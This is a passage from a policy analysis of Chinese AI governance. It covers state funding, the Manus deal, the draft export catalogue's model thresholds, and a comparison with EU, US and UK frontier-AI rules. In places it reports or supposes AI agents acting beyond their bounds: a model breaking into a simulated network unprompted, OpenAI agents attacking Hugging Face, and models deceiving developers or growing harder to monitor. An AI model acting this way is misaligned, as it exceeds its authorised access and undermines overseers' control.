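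The CAC's strongest power here is indirect. It can refuse a filing, and a company that expects a refusal may decide that a model isn't worth the cost of training. This pressure is greatest on developers that depend on Chinese consumers. It is much weaker on developers that earn their money abroad or want a model mainly to improve their own research, because they don't need the market that the CAC would close to them.

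The mandatory agent standard is the next binding text likely to be relevant to loss of control. However, it would probably cover how agents behave, and a company can train a larger model without turning it into an agent. A comprehensive AI law could go further, but no published bill includes a power to halt training.

Some in China have proposed such a rule. Colville reports that on 30 September Zeng Yi, who directs a Beijing institute on AI safety, argued in a Party School newspaper that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligent AI until it is guaranteed to be controllable. He also wanted people to stay involved in any recursive self-improvement. To enforce either idea, the government would need to know about large training runs before they began and have access to models that never reach the public. CAC officials already examine training data and algorithms, but they do so when a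 company applies to launch a service, which is too late to slow the training of the model behind it.

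## How the state funds, steers and restrains Chinese AI companies

Other parts of the Chinese state can influence a laboratory well before the CAC reviews its service. They pay for computing power, encourage banks to lend, decide whether foreigners may buy a laboratory, and control which technology may leave the country. If Beijing already used these powers to decide what laboratories build, it could slow their work without passing an AI law.

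### What the plans ask for

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics in DigiChina's forum on the plan. The government wants national computing hubs, national collections of training data and closer coordination between the makers of models, chips, cloud services and applications. It will also explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters, which would be the most useful of these measures to a company training a frontier model.

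AI Plus is meant to get all this into use. It aims for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A phone maker that puts a modest assistant on every handset therefore does more to meet the targets than a laboratory that trains a record-breaking model but sells it to nobody. Mint reports that Chinese companies are spending heavily to reach them.

In October 2026 the Party and the cabinet issued a guideline on "new productive forces", Xi's term for growth driven by advanced technology. According to Reuters (2026), the guideline calls for full implementation of AI Plus and a faster rollout of connected cars, AI-enabled phones and computers, and humanoid robots. The leadership also wants breakthroughs in AI theory and core technologies, so it is still pursuing frontier AI, but its numerical targets are for adoption.

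Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, argues in DigiChina's forum that officials steer companies with slogans such as "AI Plus" and "technological self-reliance". Companies respond by working to upgrade existing industries, sell to businesses and use scarce computing power efficiently. This influence is loose, and it didn't stop Alibaba from announcing in September that it would develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

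### Computing power and chips

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the same forum that American chip controls have pushed Beijing to get more out of the hardware it already has. A national computing network is meant to pool capacity and send work to underused data centres. Central planners also want more control over where new data centres are built, because local governments had rushed to build them to meet targets, often without checking whether the grid could power them or whether anyone wanted the computing.

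The third part of the effort is to move companies and public bodies onto large cloud platforms such as Alibaba's and Huawei's. China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States, according to figures Schaefer cites from a state-backed research institute. The remaining demand is spread across small, separate data centres that compete for the same limited supply of AI chips and use them less efficiently.

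The state also helps to pay for computing. The plan supports government purchases of computing services and schemes for leasing computing power, and aims to cut costs for small and medium-sized firms. Most of this probably matters more to a company adapting an existing model for hospitals than to a laboratory that needs thousands of chips for months. Frontier developers would gain more from the very large clusters, if the government builds them and lets the developers use them.

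The government wants better high-end chips and "decisive breakthroughs in key core technologies". Paul Triolo reads this as an attempt to build a complete domestic supply of hardware and software, after years of focusing on catching up in one generation of chipmaking. Schaefer doubts that more state effort will speed this up. She thinks advanced chipmaking is now an engineering problem and that officials can do more good by cutting waste.

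The push for self-reliance could temporarily slow China's best AI laboratories. The government wants AI to run on inputs that don't depend on the United States, and it promotes "secure and reliable" products partly to reduce the use of foreign ones. A laboratory that had to switch to domestic chips before they matched foreign ones would train its models more slowly. The government would then be accepting slower progress to gain independence rather than to make AI safer.

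### Whose money it is

Any estimate of the state's share of Chinese AI investment depends heavily on what it counts, such as whether it includes bank lending. Triolo reports that major Chinese banks began lending more to technology firms in early 2026, some aiming for growth of around 30%, and that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. This lending could count as public money because the big banks are mostly state-owned, although the total covers every kind of technology and the borrowers have to repay it. Only the part that a commercial lender would have refused, or charged more for, is a subsidy.

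Other forms of support raise similar problems. If a city fund and a private investor both invest in a start-up, an estimate can count the whole round as state-backed or only the city's share. A data centre run by a state-owned company may be industrial policy or an ordinary business. Discounted computing time may not appear in investment figures. Depending on these choices, an analyst can arrive at a very large or a fairly small public share without making an arithmetical mistake. A comparison with American spending only makes sense if it treats both countries the same way.

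The best-known laboratories did not begin as government projects. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot AI was a venture-backed start-up. Triolo listed the model developers Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax, and chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads, among the companies that had recently gone public, and expected Moonshot to follow. Companies with access to such investors can survive losing a government grant, but Beijing could still hurt them by denying them computing power, customers or permission to raise money.

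It is hard to say how much state support has improved the models. Private laboratories produced many of the famous ones, so subsidies alone don't explain their success, but these laboratories also draw on state-funded research. Ben Murphy points out that state-run universities and institutes produce a much greater share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in the United States, where company laboratories do more of the research. Chinese planners worry that companies don't make enough use of those discoveries.

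Their answer, according to Murphy, is to give companies more power. The plan would give them a larger role in national technology decisions. On state-funded projects, leading companies would have more say over their partners, spending and technical approach, which is nearly the opposite of the state directing a lab's work. Murphy cautions that the plan gives few specifics, so officials could still interfere a good deal in practice.

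### A brake on wasteful investment

The October guideline also tells officials to avoid bubbles, blind investment and "swarm-like" rushes into high-tech sectors. Officials responsible for major losses will be held to account, and the leadership promises to ban the abuse of policies "in the name of developing new productive forces".

The warning seems aimed mainly at local governments. Their officials are under pressure to show results in whatever sector Beijing favours, and opening a data centre counts as a result even if it is half empty. The leadership's worry about blind investment is evidence that some state money has done little good, although neither the guideline nor Schaefer gives a figure for the waste.

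This restraint could speed up frontier AI. If cities stop buying scarce chips for data centres that nobody uses, more should be left for companies that can use them well. The guideline also promises a stronger supply of computing power, algorithms and data. Its tighter oversight limits bad investments but does not restrict the training of larger models, so it is not a Chinese version of pacing, though the headline might suggest that. The guideline does repeat Xi's earlier call for monitoring and emergency-response systems.

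### The Manus case

Beijing has been much more forceful about who owns AI companies. In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the Ministry of Commerce reviewed the deal, the NDRC then led a security review, and the deal was reversed as a result.

The case shows how far Beijing thinks its authority extends. Manus had left the mainland and the buyer was American, yet Chinese regulators still had enough power over the people or the technology involved to undo the sale. They objected to the transfer, but nothing in ChinaTalk's account suggests that they objected to Manus building more capable agents. The ministry that led the security review also leads AI Plus.

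The ministries used their powers over investment to stop Meta's purchase. Under the export rules proposed in October 2026, a similar sale could need an export licence if the company held listed technology, because control of that technology would pass to a foreign buyer. ChinaTalk concludes that moving a company's legal home abroad would no longer remove it from Chinese jurisdiction. Some founders may respond by starting their companies abroad.

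### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, which lists technologies that companies may not transfer abroad or may transfer only with a licence. Of the proposed additions, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six bans and 17 restrictions among the proposed AI entries.

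China has kept such a catalogue since 2001. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), China added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app to an American company. The latest revision covered battery manufacturing. The translator's introduction to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* interprets that change as a sign that China was confident it led the world in the field.

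The commerce ministry gives safety as a main reason for the AI entries. In answers reprinted by IT之家 (2026), it said that criminals or hostile groups could use AI to write malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that controls would keep AI under human control. The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that "this is more than routine maintenance", pointing out that Beijing had chosen industries in which China has a growing edge.

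Both explanations fit parts of the draft. A ban on exporting tools that generate malicious code is easy to defend on safety grounds, while restrictions on memory chip design look much more like protecting a commercial asset. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security", so Chinese officials may not see these as separate motives. But human control has a narrower meaning in the ministry's answer than in Xi's speeches. The ministry is controlling who gets a technology, which would not prevent a dangerous model from becoming more dangerous inside China.

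Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the proposed AI entries. The export bans would cover AI-driven malicious code and some systems for checking whether images or recordings are authentic. They would also cover agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems, and large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. Companies would need a licence to export tools that find software vulnerabilities, capable agent technology, designs for certain AI and memory chips, and software that coordinates clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. The list also includes technology for translating between Chinese and minority languages, if it exceeds a certain quality.

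### When a large model needs a licence

For large models the draft would control the "core technology". That includes the weights, important intermediate versions saved during training, source code, the design of the model, and methods for training it or running it faster. Lawyers at Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal, as well as ChinaTalk, read the draft as setting three alternative tests, any one of which is enough:

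- The developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train the model. On Epoch AI's estimates, which ChinaTalk cites, the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the threshold.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk names four Chinese models above this size: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.
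- The model ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency.

The parameter test matters most now. Many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of a very large model is active for each task. This saves computing power, so a test based on computation alone would make these models look weaker than they are. Developers could avoid the parameter test by keeping their models just under 2 trillion parameters, but models are getting larger. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above 1 trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next ones to exceed 2 trillion.

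The ranking test is much vaguer. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any, and their rankings often differ. A fairly weak model could meet the test because many people use it. Because the test uses the rank at the time of export, a company could need a licence in March but not in June, if competitors had overtaken it by then.

A separate entry covers training data. A company would need a licence to export a model trained on "important data", which the CAC defines broadly as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that this applies even if the data never leave China, because the model made from them does. The model would be exempt if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training material and don't substantially improve its ability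 to develop core technologies in the field concerned, the company takes security measures, and the model doesn't reproduce the data. Important data that anyone may lawfully obtain would also be exempt.

The Straits Times article, from Bloomberg, combines the two entries and describes a restriction on models that are trained on important data and also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. Under that reading, a developer could escape the size test by keeping important data out of training. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report, mentions no such condition, and the lawyers' readings are more detailed, so the tests are probably separate.

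### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, so it would meet the parameter test regardless of what data Moonshot used or where the model ranked. It would not meet the computation test. Much of K3 is already outside the rule, however, because Moonshot has published the weights and the draft exempts technology that has entered the public domain. Foreigners could keep downloading K3 and running it as they liked.

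The exemption doesn't cover anything Moonshot kept private. According to ChinaTalk, developers of open-weight models usually withhold their training code and data-preparation tools. Moonshot would probably need a licence to share K3's private training code with a foreign partner.

A new model of the same size, with weights that nobody outside Moonshot had seen, would be a better test of the draft. The treatment would depend mainly on how Moonshot took the model abroad:

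| What Moonshot does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Keeps the model in China for its own research | No export, so no licence |
| Sells foreigners access through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls on large models |
| Puts a lightweight version on devices abroad | Outside the controls on large models |
| Runs the full model on its own cloud abroad | Export; an automatic licence may be available |
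| Gives a foreign customer the weights to run itself | Export; needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Export; an automatic licence may be available |

Under the last two rows, Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to give the weights to one foreign bank, but might get an automatic one to give them to the whole world, including the bank. Automatic licences would be granted more or less as soon as a company files. This makes little sense as a safety measure. It makes more sense as industrial policy, since open weights have won Chinese companies users and trust abroad, and the ministry says it wants to encourage openness.

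A company with an automatic licence would still have to tell the state before publishing. The easier licensing also applies only to restricted technologies, so a developer could not use it to publish a tool on the banned list for the first time. Tools already in the public domain would remain exempt. Akin notes that the ministry has not released all the details of how easier licensing would work.

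The ministry would make similar allowances for Chinese companies that build their own computing centres abroad or send chip designs to foreign factories. The allowance for chip designs suggests that it expects Chinese designers to keep needing those factories, despite the plans for self-reliance. Xinhua adds that exports for joint work among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization will get extra help, which gives Beijing something to offer countries that join.

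### What is already in force

Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies. According to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), this covers transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing its use abroad, and any change that puts its owner under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases. Companies must report the recipient, the country, the intended use and the approximate price. Transfers that were under way but unfinished on 16 October must also be registered.

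Registration is not a licence, and companies decide whether they need to register. The ministry says it wants to learn what companies export and to guard against risks. According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a system, and the form also covers exports made without a contract, which may mean open-source releases and code shared within a corporate group. The listed triggers concern deals, so an engineer who takes a job abroad does not clearly fall under any of them, but taking source code along might.

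The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) reported that the consultation was over and defended the proposals, but gave no date for the final version. A legal note posted on 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), still described the controls as proposed, though it may have been written earlier. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue since. The thresholds could still change, and until the final version takes effect, only the duty to register applies.

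### Whether laboratories now build differently

The draft may already have affected some models. In November, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reported that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were worse at attacking computer systems and better at defending them. Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

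This is the best evidence that Beijing can change a model's abilities as well as its answers about politics. Companies acted even before the ban had legal force. Developers that sell abroad have a reason to act early, because a model that could write malicious code might become impossible to export.

But the timing doesn't prove that the draft was the cause. Z.ai had reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in August, two months before the draft appeared. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and other developers would want to avoid similar reports about their own models. Anthropic had kept its most capable cyber model from general release without a Chinese rule requiring it to. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in Hong Kong that the cyber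 abilities of models would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm", and this may have been his sincere view. Alibaba could also have had commercial reasons to keep its weights private, since a company can charge more easily for a model that others can't copy.

The companies also changed the models they released, but they may have kept different versions internally. If Tencent removed cyber functions just before launch, its engineers may still have the stronger version. The change doesn't show that Tencent trained a smaller model, trained it more slowly or stopped using AI to help build the next one.

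If the final rules resemble the draft, the limits on sending very large models abroad seem likely to hamper development less than Bloomberg expects. Bloomberg points out that laboratories are training ever larger models, but foreign customers could still pay to use a restricted model over the internet, and the developer could apply for an automatic licence to run it on its own servers abroad. The limits would mainly hurt companies whose customers insist on holding the weights themselves.

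Beijing's control over Chinese AI companies is therefore uneven. It has strong control over foreign ownership, as Meta found, and is tightening its control over technology transfers. It also has considerable influence over where companies apply AI, through its plans, purchases and cheap computing. It can discourage a few specific model abilities, and Chinese developers seem quick to notice when it does. There is little sign that it decides how large or how generally capable the next model will be.

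Charles Li of TeamT5, an organisation that tracks cyber activity in Asia, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees the cyber capabilities of frontier models as strategic assets. That view would give Beijing good reason to keep those capabilities from other countries, but little reason to stop Chinese companies from building them. Under the draft, Alibaba could train its 10-trillion-parameter model and use it inside China without an export licence, however capable the model is.

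## Comparison with American, European and British regulation

Like China, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom let companies train models of any size without a license, and none of them limits how capable a model may become. The four differ in what a developer must tell officials and when, and in whether anyone can keep the finished model off the market.

The table shows regulation as of early December 2026. Its American column lists federal and state measures separately because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law and the states have acted on their own, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

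| Question | China | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty? | Offering the public a service that could sway opinion | Putting a general-purpose model on the EU market; more duties above 10^25 FLOP | Federal: nothing specific to frontier models. California: training above 10^26 operations | Nothing specific to frontier models |
| What applies during training? | Data law and some ethics reviews | Notice to the Commission; risk assessment | Federal: voluntary controls. California: a published safety plan | General law, such as data protection |
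| What applies to internal use? | No filing | Unclear if the model never reaches the market | Federal: voluntary controls. California: regular risk summaries to the state | General law |
| What applies at release? | Security review before launch | Documents and safeguards, but no prior approval | Federal: voluntary testing. California: a published report | Voluntary testing |
| Who checks? | The CAC | The Commission's AI Office | Federal testers by agreement; state officials | AI Security Institute by agreement |
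| What is the penalty? | Fines or suspension of the service | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | California: up to $1 million per violation | None specific to frontier safety |
| Can the state halt a model? | It can block a public service | It can take a model off the EU market | No general power | No general power |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest of these laws. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring, but one part regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

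The EU AI Act imposes heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can contest this presumption, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate models below the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice can be due while the model is still in training. China has no similar requirement.

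The provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists the risks providers must address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

These duties depend on where a company sells its model, not where the company is based. The largest Chinese training runs have used about twice as much computation as the European threshold. A Chinese company that sold such a model in Europe would have to assess the risk of losing control of it, which no binding Chinese rule requires.

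The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

So far the AI Office has mostly requested information from companies. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

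In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, how these had affected Europe and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Checking providers' answers is harder. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk describes an open letter whose signatories complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

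Most large Western developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, though Meta had not signed by the end of July, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

The AI Act is least clear about models that a company never sells, because it exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A company that plans to sell its model cannot rely much on this exemption, since under the Commission's guidelines its duties begin when the main training run starts. But a company that used a model only to help build the next one might have no duties under the Act until the successor was ready to sell.

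### The United States

The US federal government wants as few restrictions on AI as possible. In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that opposed a new federal AI regulator and asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Trump still held this view on 19 November, when he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*).

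His administration does want early access to powerful models. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, test models before release. The center had completed more than 40 assessments by the time Google, Microsoft and xAI joined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But it has no permanent basis in law, and developers can decline to take part.

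In June Trump signed an executive order asking developers for up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before other trusted partners receive them. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for which models qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licences or permits. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how demanding the tests are.

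On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord covers training, which most binding rules barely address. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it only "morally binding".

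American companies that tried to slow down together could also face antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI, and that the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards may raise similar concerns.

The US government can still put pressure on a developer without an AI law. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic has sued to overturn the designation. These powers can make a company lose customers or money, but they don't include a general power to withdraw a dangerous model.

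The binding American rules on frontier safety come from the states. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

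California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a large AI developer. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million in the EU.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois requires safety audits, and new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors.

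The White House has tried to stop other states from passing similar laws. In February, it called a Utah bill with the same 10^26 threshold "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Federal policy may become stricter. On 17 October Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's new task force on AI, said it was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. The task force's recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

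In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voters' worries about AI influenced the result. The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. It would require frontier developers to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviews, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties in these areas. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline under which more protective state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The government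 would then learn more about recursive self-improvement, the activity Amodei most wants to slow, but the bill would not limit its speed. Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI statute. Before the 2024 election the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but it has not passed such a law in government. Regulators instead apply existing law to AI. The Information Commissioner, for example, can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully and can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. Such an order could disrupt a training run, but only because of the data used in it, regardless of the model's capabilities.

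Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Companies voluntarily agree to give it access to models before release. The institute cannot force a company to hand over a model, fine it or delay a launch. It can warn ministers and publish its findings, so a company that ignored a bad result would mostly risk its reputation.

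Britain's AI Security Institute can download and test open-weight models without an agreement. It also gives away much of its testing software, so laboratories outside its authority can use its methods. British tests can affect the reputation of a Chinese model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, but Britain cannot use them to stop Moonshot from training another.

### One model under four systems

Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion trains a frontier model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to pass every threshold in the table. Its engineers expect the model to be unusually good at writing software.

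In China the company would not have to tell the CAC about the training run. In the EU, if it planned to sell the model there, it would have to notify the Commission and begin assessing the risks. In California it would need a published safety plan, but no official would have to approve the plan or the run. In Britain it could choose whether to invite the AI Security Institute to test early versions.

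The engineers then use the finished model to help build its successor. California's law fits this stage best, because it requires the company to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU could ask questions if the company intended to sell the model, but its authority would be doubtful if the model never left the laboratory. Neither China nor Britain has a rule aimed at this stage.

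If a model broke into a simulated company network during internal tests without being asked to, the EU would expect the developer to reduce the risk before selling the model. California would expect the developer to follow the safety plan it wrote, which could be strict or vague. In China, TC260's framework recommends safeguards but doesn't require them. American federal agencies and Britain's AI Security Institute would learn of the result only if the developer told them or gave them access.

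The company decides to launch a chatbot anyway. China is now the strictest of the four, because the CAC must review the service before it opens to the public. That review would probably focus on the chatbot's answers and could miss the problem with the network. In the other three places the company could launch without permission, though European law would require it to have assessed and reduced the risk by then, and California would require a public report.

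Publishing the weights would change the order again. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some of its duties, but not those with systemic risk, and California's law makes no exception for open weights. In China, publishing the weights alone might not count as providing a public service, so the company might not have to make the filing. If the draft export catalogue became final, the company would have to notify the state, but it could probably get an automatic licence.

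If an agent built on the model later attacked a real company, the developer would have to report a serious incident to the EU without undue delay, and a Chinese network operator would have to report serious damage to the authorities. California's definition of a reportable incident covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so an attack that only cost the victim money might not count. In Britain, any duty to report would depend on other laws and on details such as whether the attack exposed personal data.

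If officials then wanted to stop the model, the Commission could order its withdrawal from the European market, and the CAC could shut down the Chinese chatbot. California could sue for a penalty. In 2024 its governor vetoed a tougher bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Britain could ask the company to stop. In all four places, the developer could probably keep running the model in its own laboratory unless another law gave officials grounds to intervene.

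If the company trained a smaller model, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest Chinese training runs, it would still have the European duties for systemic risk, but the model would fall below California's threshold. The Chinese filing would stay the same.

### Does China regulate more than the West?

China regulates public chatbots more strictly than the United States, the European Union or Britain. It is the only one of the four that requires a company to pass a government review before releasing a chatbot to the public. Mint contrasts China's binding national rules with the US government's main framework for managing AI risks, which is voluntary.

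The claim is much weaker for the EU. Both the EU and China now require labels on some AI-generated content. The AI Act also has detailed rules for "high-risk" uses, although the EU has postponed most of them to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The EU requires more than China does on the training of large models.

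The number of AI laws in a country is a poor measure of how much freedom a frontier developer has there. American states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 alone, according to the CCIA, a technology trade group, but many states' laws cover narrow subjects. A single Chinese launch review could restrict a chatbot company more than dozens of these laws.

### Is Western law stricter on catastrophic risk?

European and Californian law is stricter than Chinese law on dangers such as loss of control, at least on paper. Both require large developers to assess these dangers, and both attach penalties. China addresses them most fully in a non-binding framework. British law and American federal law don't require such assessments either.

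No one has yet shown that stricter laws make models safer. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California's law had been in force for six months and the European duties for almost a year, although the Commission could not yet impose fines. The attack shows that a developer operating where these duties apply can still lose control of its agents, though one failure doesn't prove that the laws are useless.

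Leading American AI companies publish results from tests for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese developers publish few. The American companies began doing so before any law required it, so company habits and public pressure may explain more of the difference than the law does.

China's written rules could also catch up quickly. If its planned mandatory standard for agents included tests for loss of control, Chinese law would be stricter on that danger than American federal law is now. EU law would still be stricter on models that are not agents.

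### Control over political content

China differs most from the United States, the European Union and Britain in using its launch review to control political content. The 2023 measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the CAC tests whether a chatbot refuses politically forbidden questions. A company could not lawfully offer the Chinese public a model that spoke freely about the Party's leaders, even if the model were very safe.

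Western governments also interfere with what AI produces. Britain makes online platforms deal with illegal content, and European providers of the most capable models must address harmful manipulation. In 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that his administration considered ideologically neutral. But none of these governments requires a chatbot to agree with the ruling party before it can launch. Lennett reports that the White House's March framework called for banning the government from "coercing technology providers" to alter AI-generated content.

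Because of this political purpose, some Chinese rules that look like safety rules do little to improve safety. A longer list of forbidden topics, for example, makes the law stricter but doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. Yet pursuing that purpose has given the CAC practical experience that Western regulators lack. Its officials already examine training data before a launch, and Chinese companies are used to waiting for their decision. Beijing could add tests for dangerous capabilities to that review. The EU would first have to create an approval procedure, and the United States would probably need a new act of Congress.

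## Whether a slowdown would keep China behind the United States

The main Chinese objection to a slowdown is that it would make America's lead permanent. According to Enikos, an analyst at the research firm Omdia told the Guardian that Beijing sees American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in the US advantage. Chinese officials haven't said this so directly, although Xi's complaint about "overstretching the national security concept" comes close. The objection is valid for only some pacing agreements. It also assumes that China would catch up if nobody slowed down, which is far from certain.

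### How far behind China is

According to the research organisation Epoch AI, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. Epoch AI measures this lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The lag ranged from four to 14 months in data through December 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones and found that the open-weight models were four months behind on average. This comparison is a rough guide to the national gap because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

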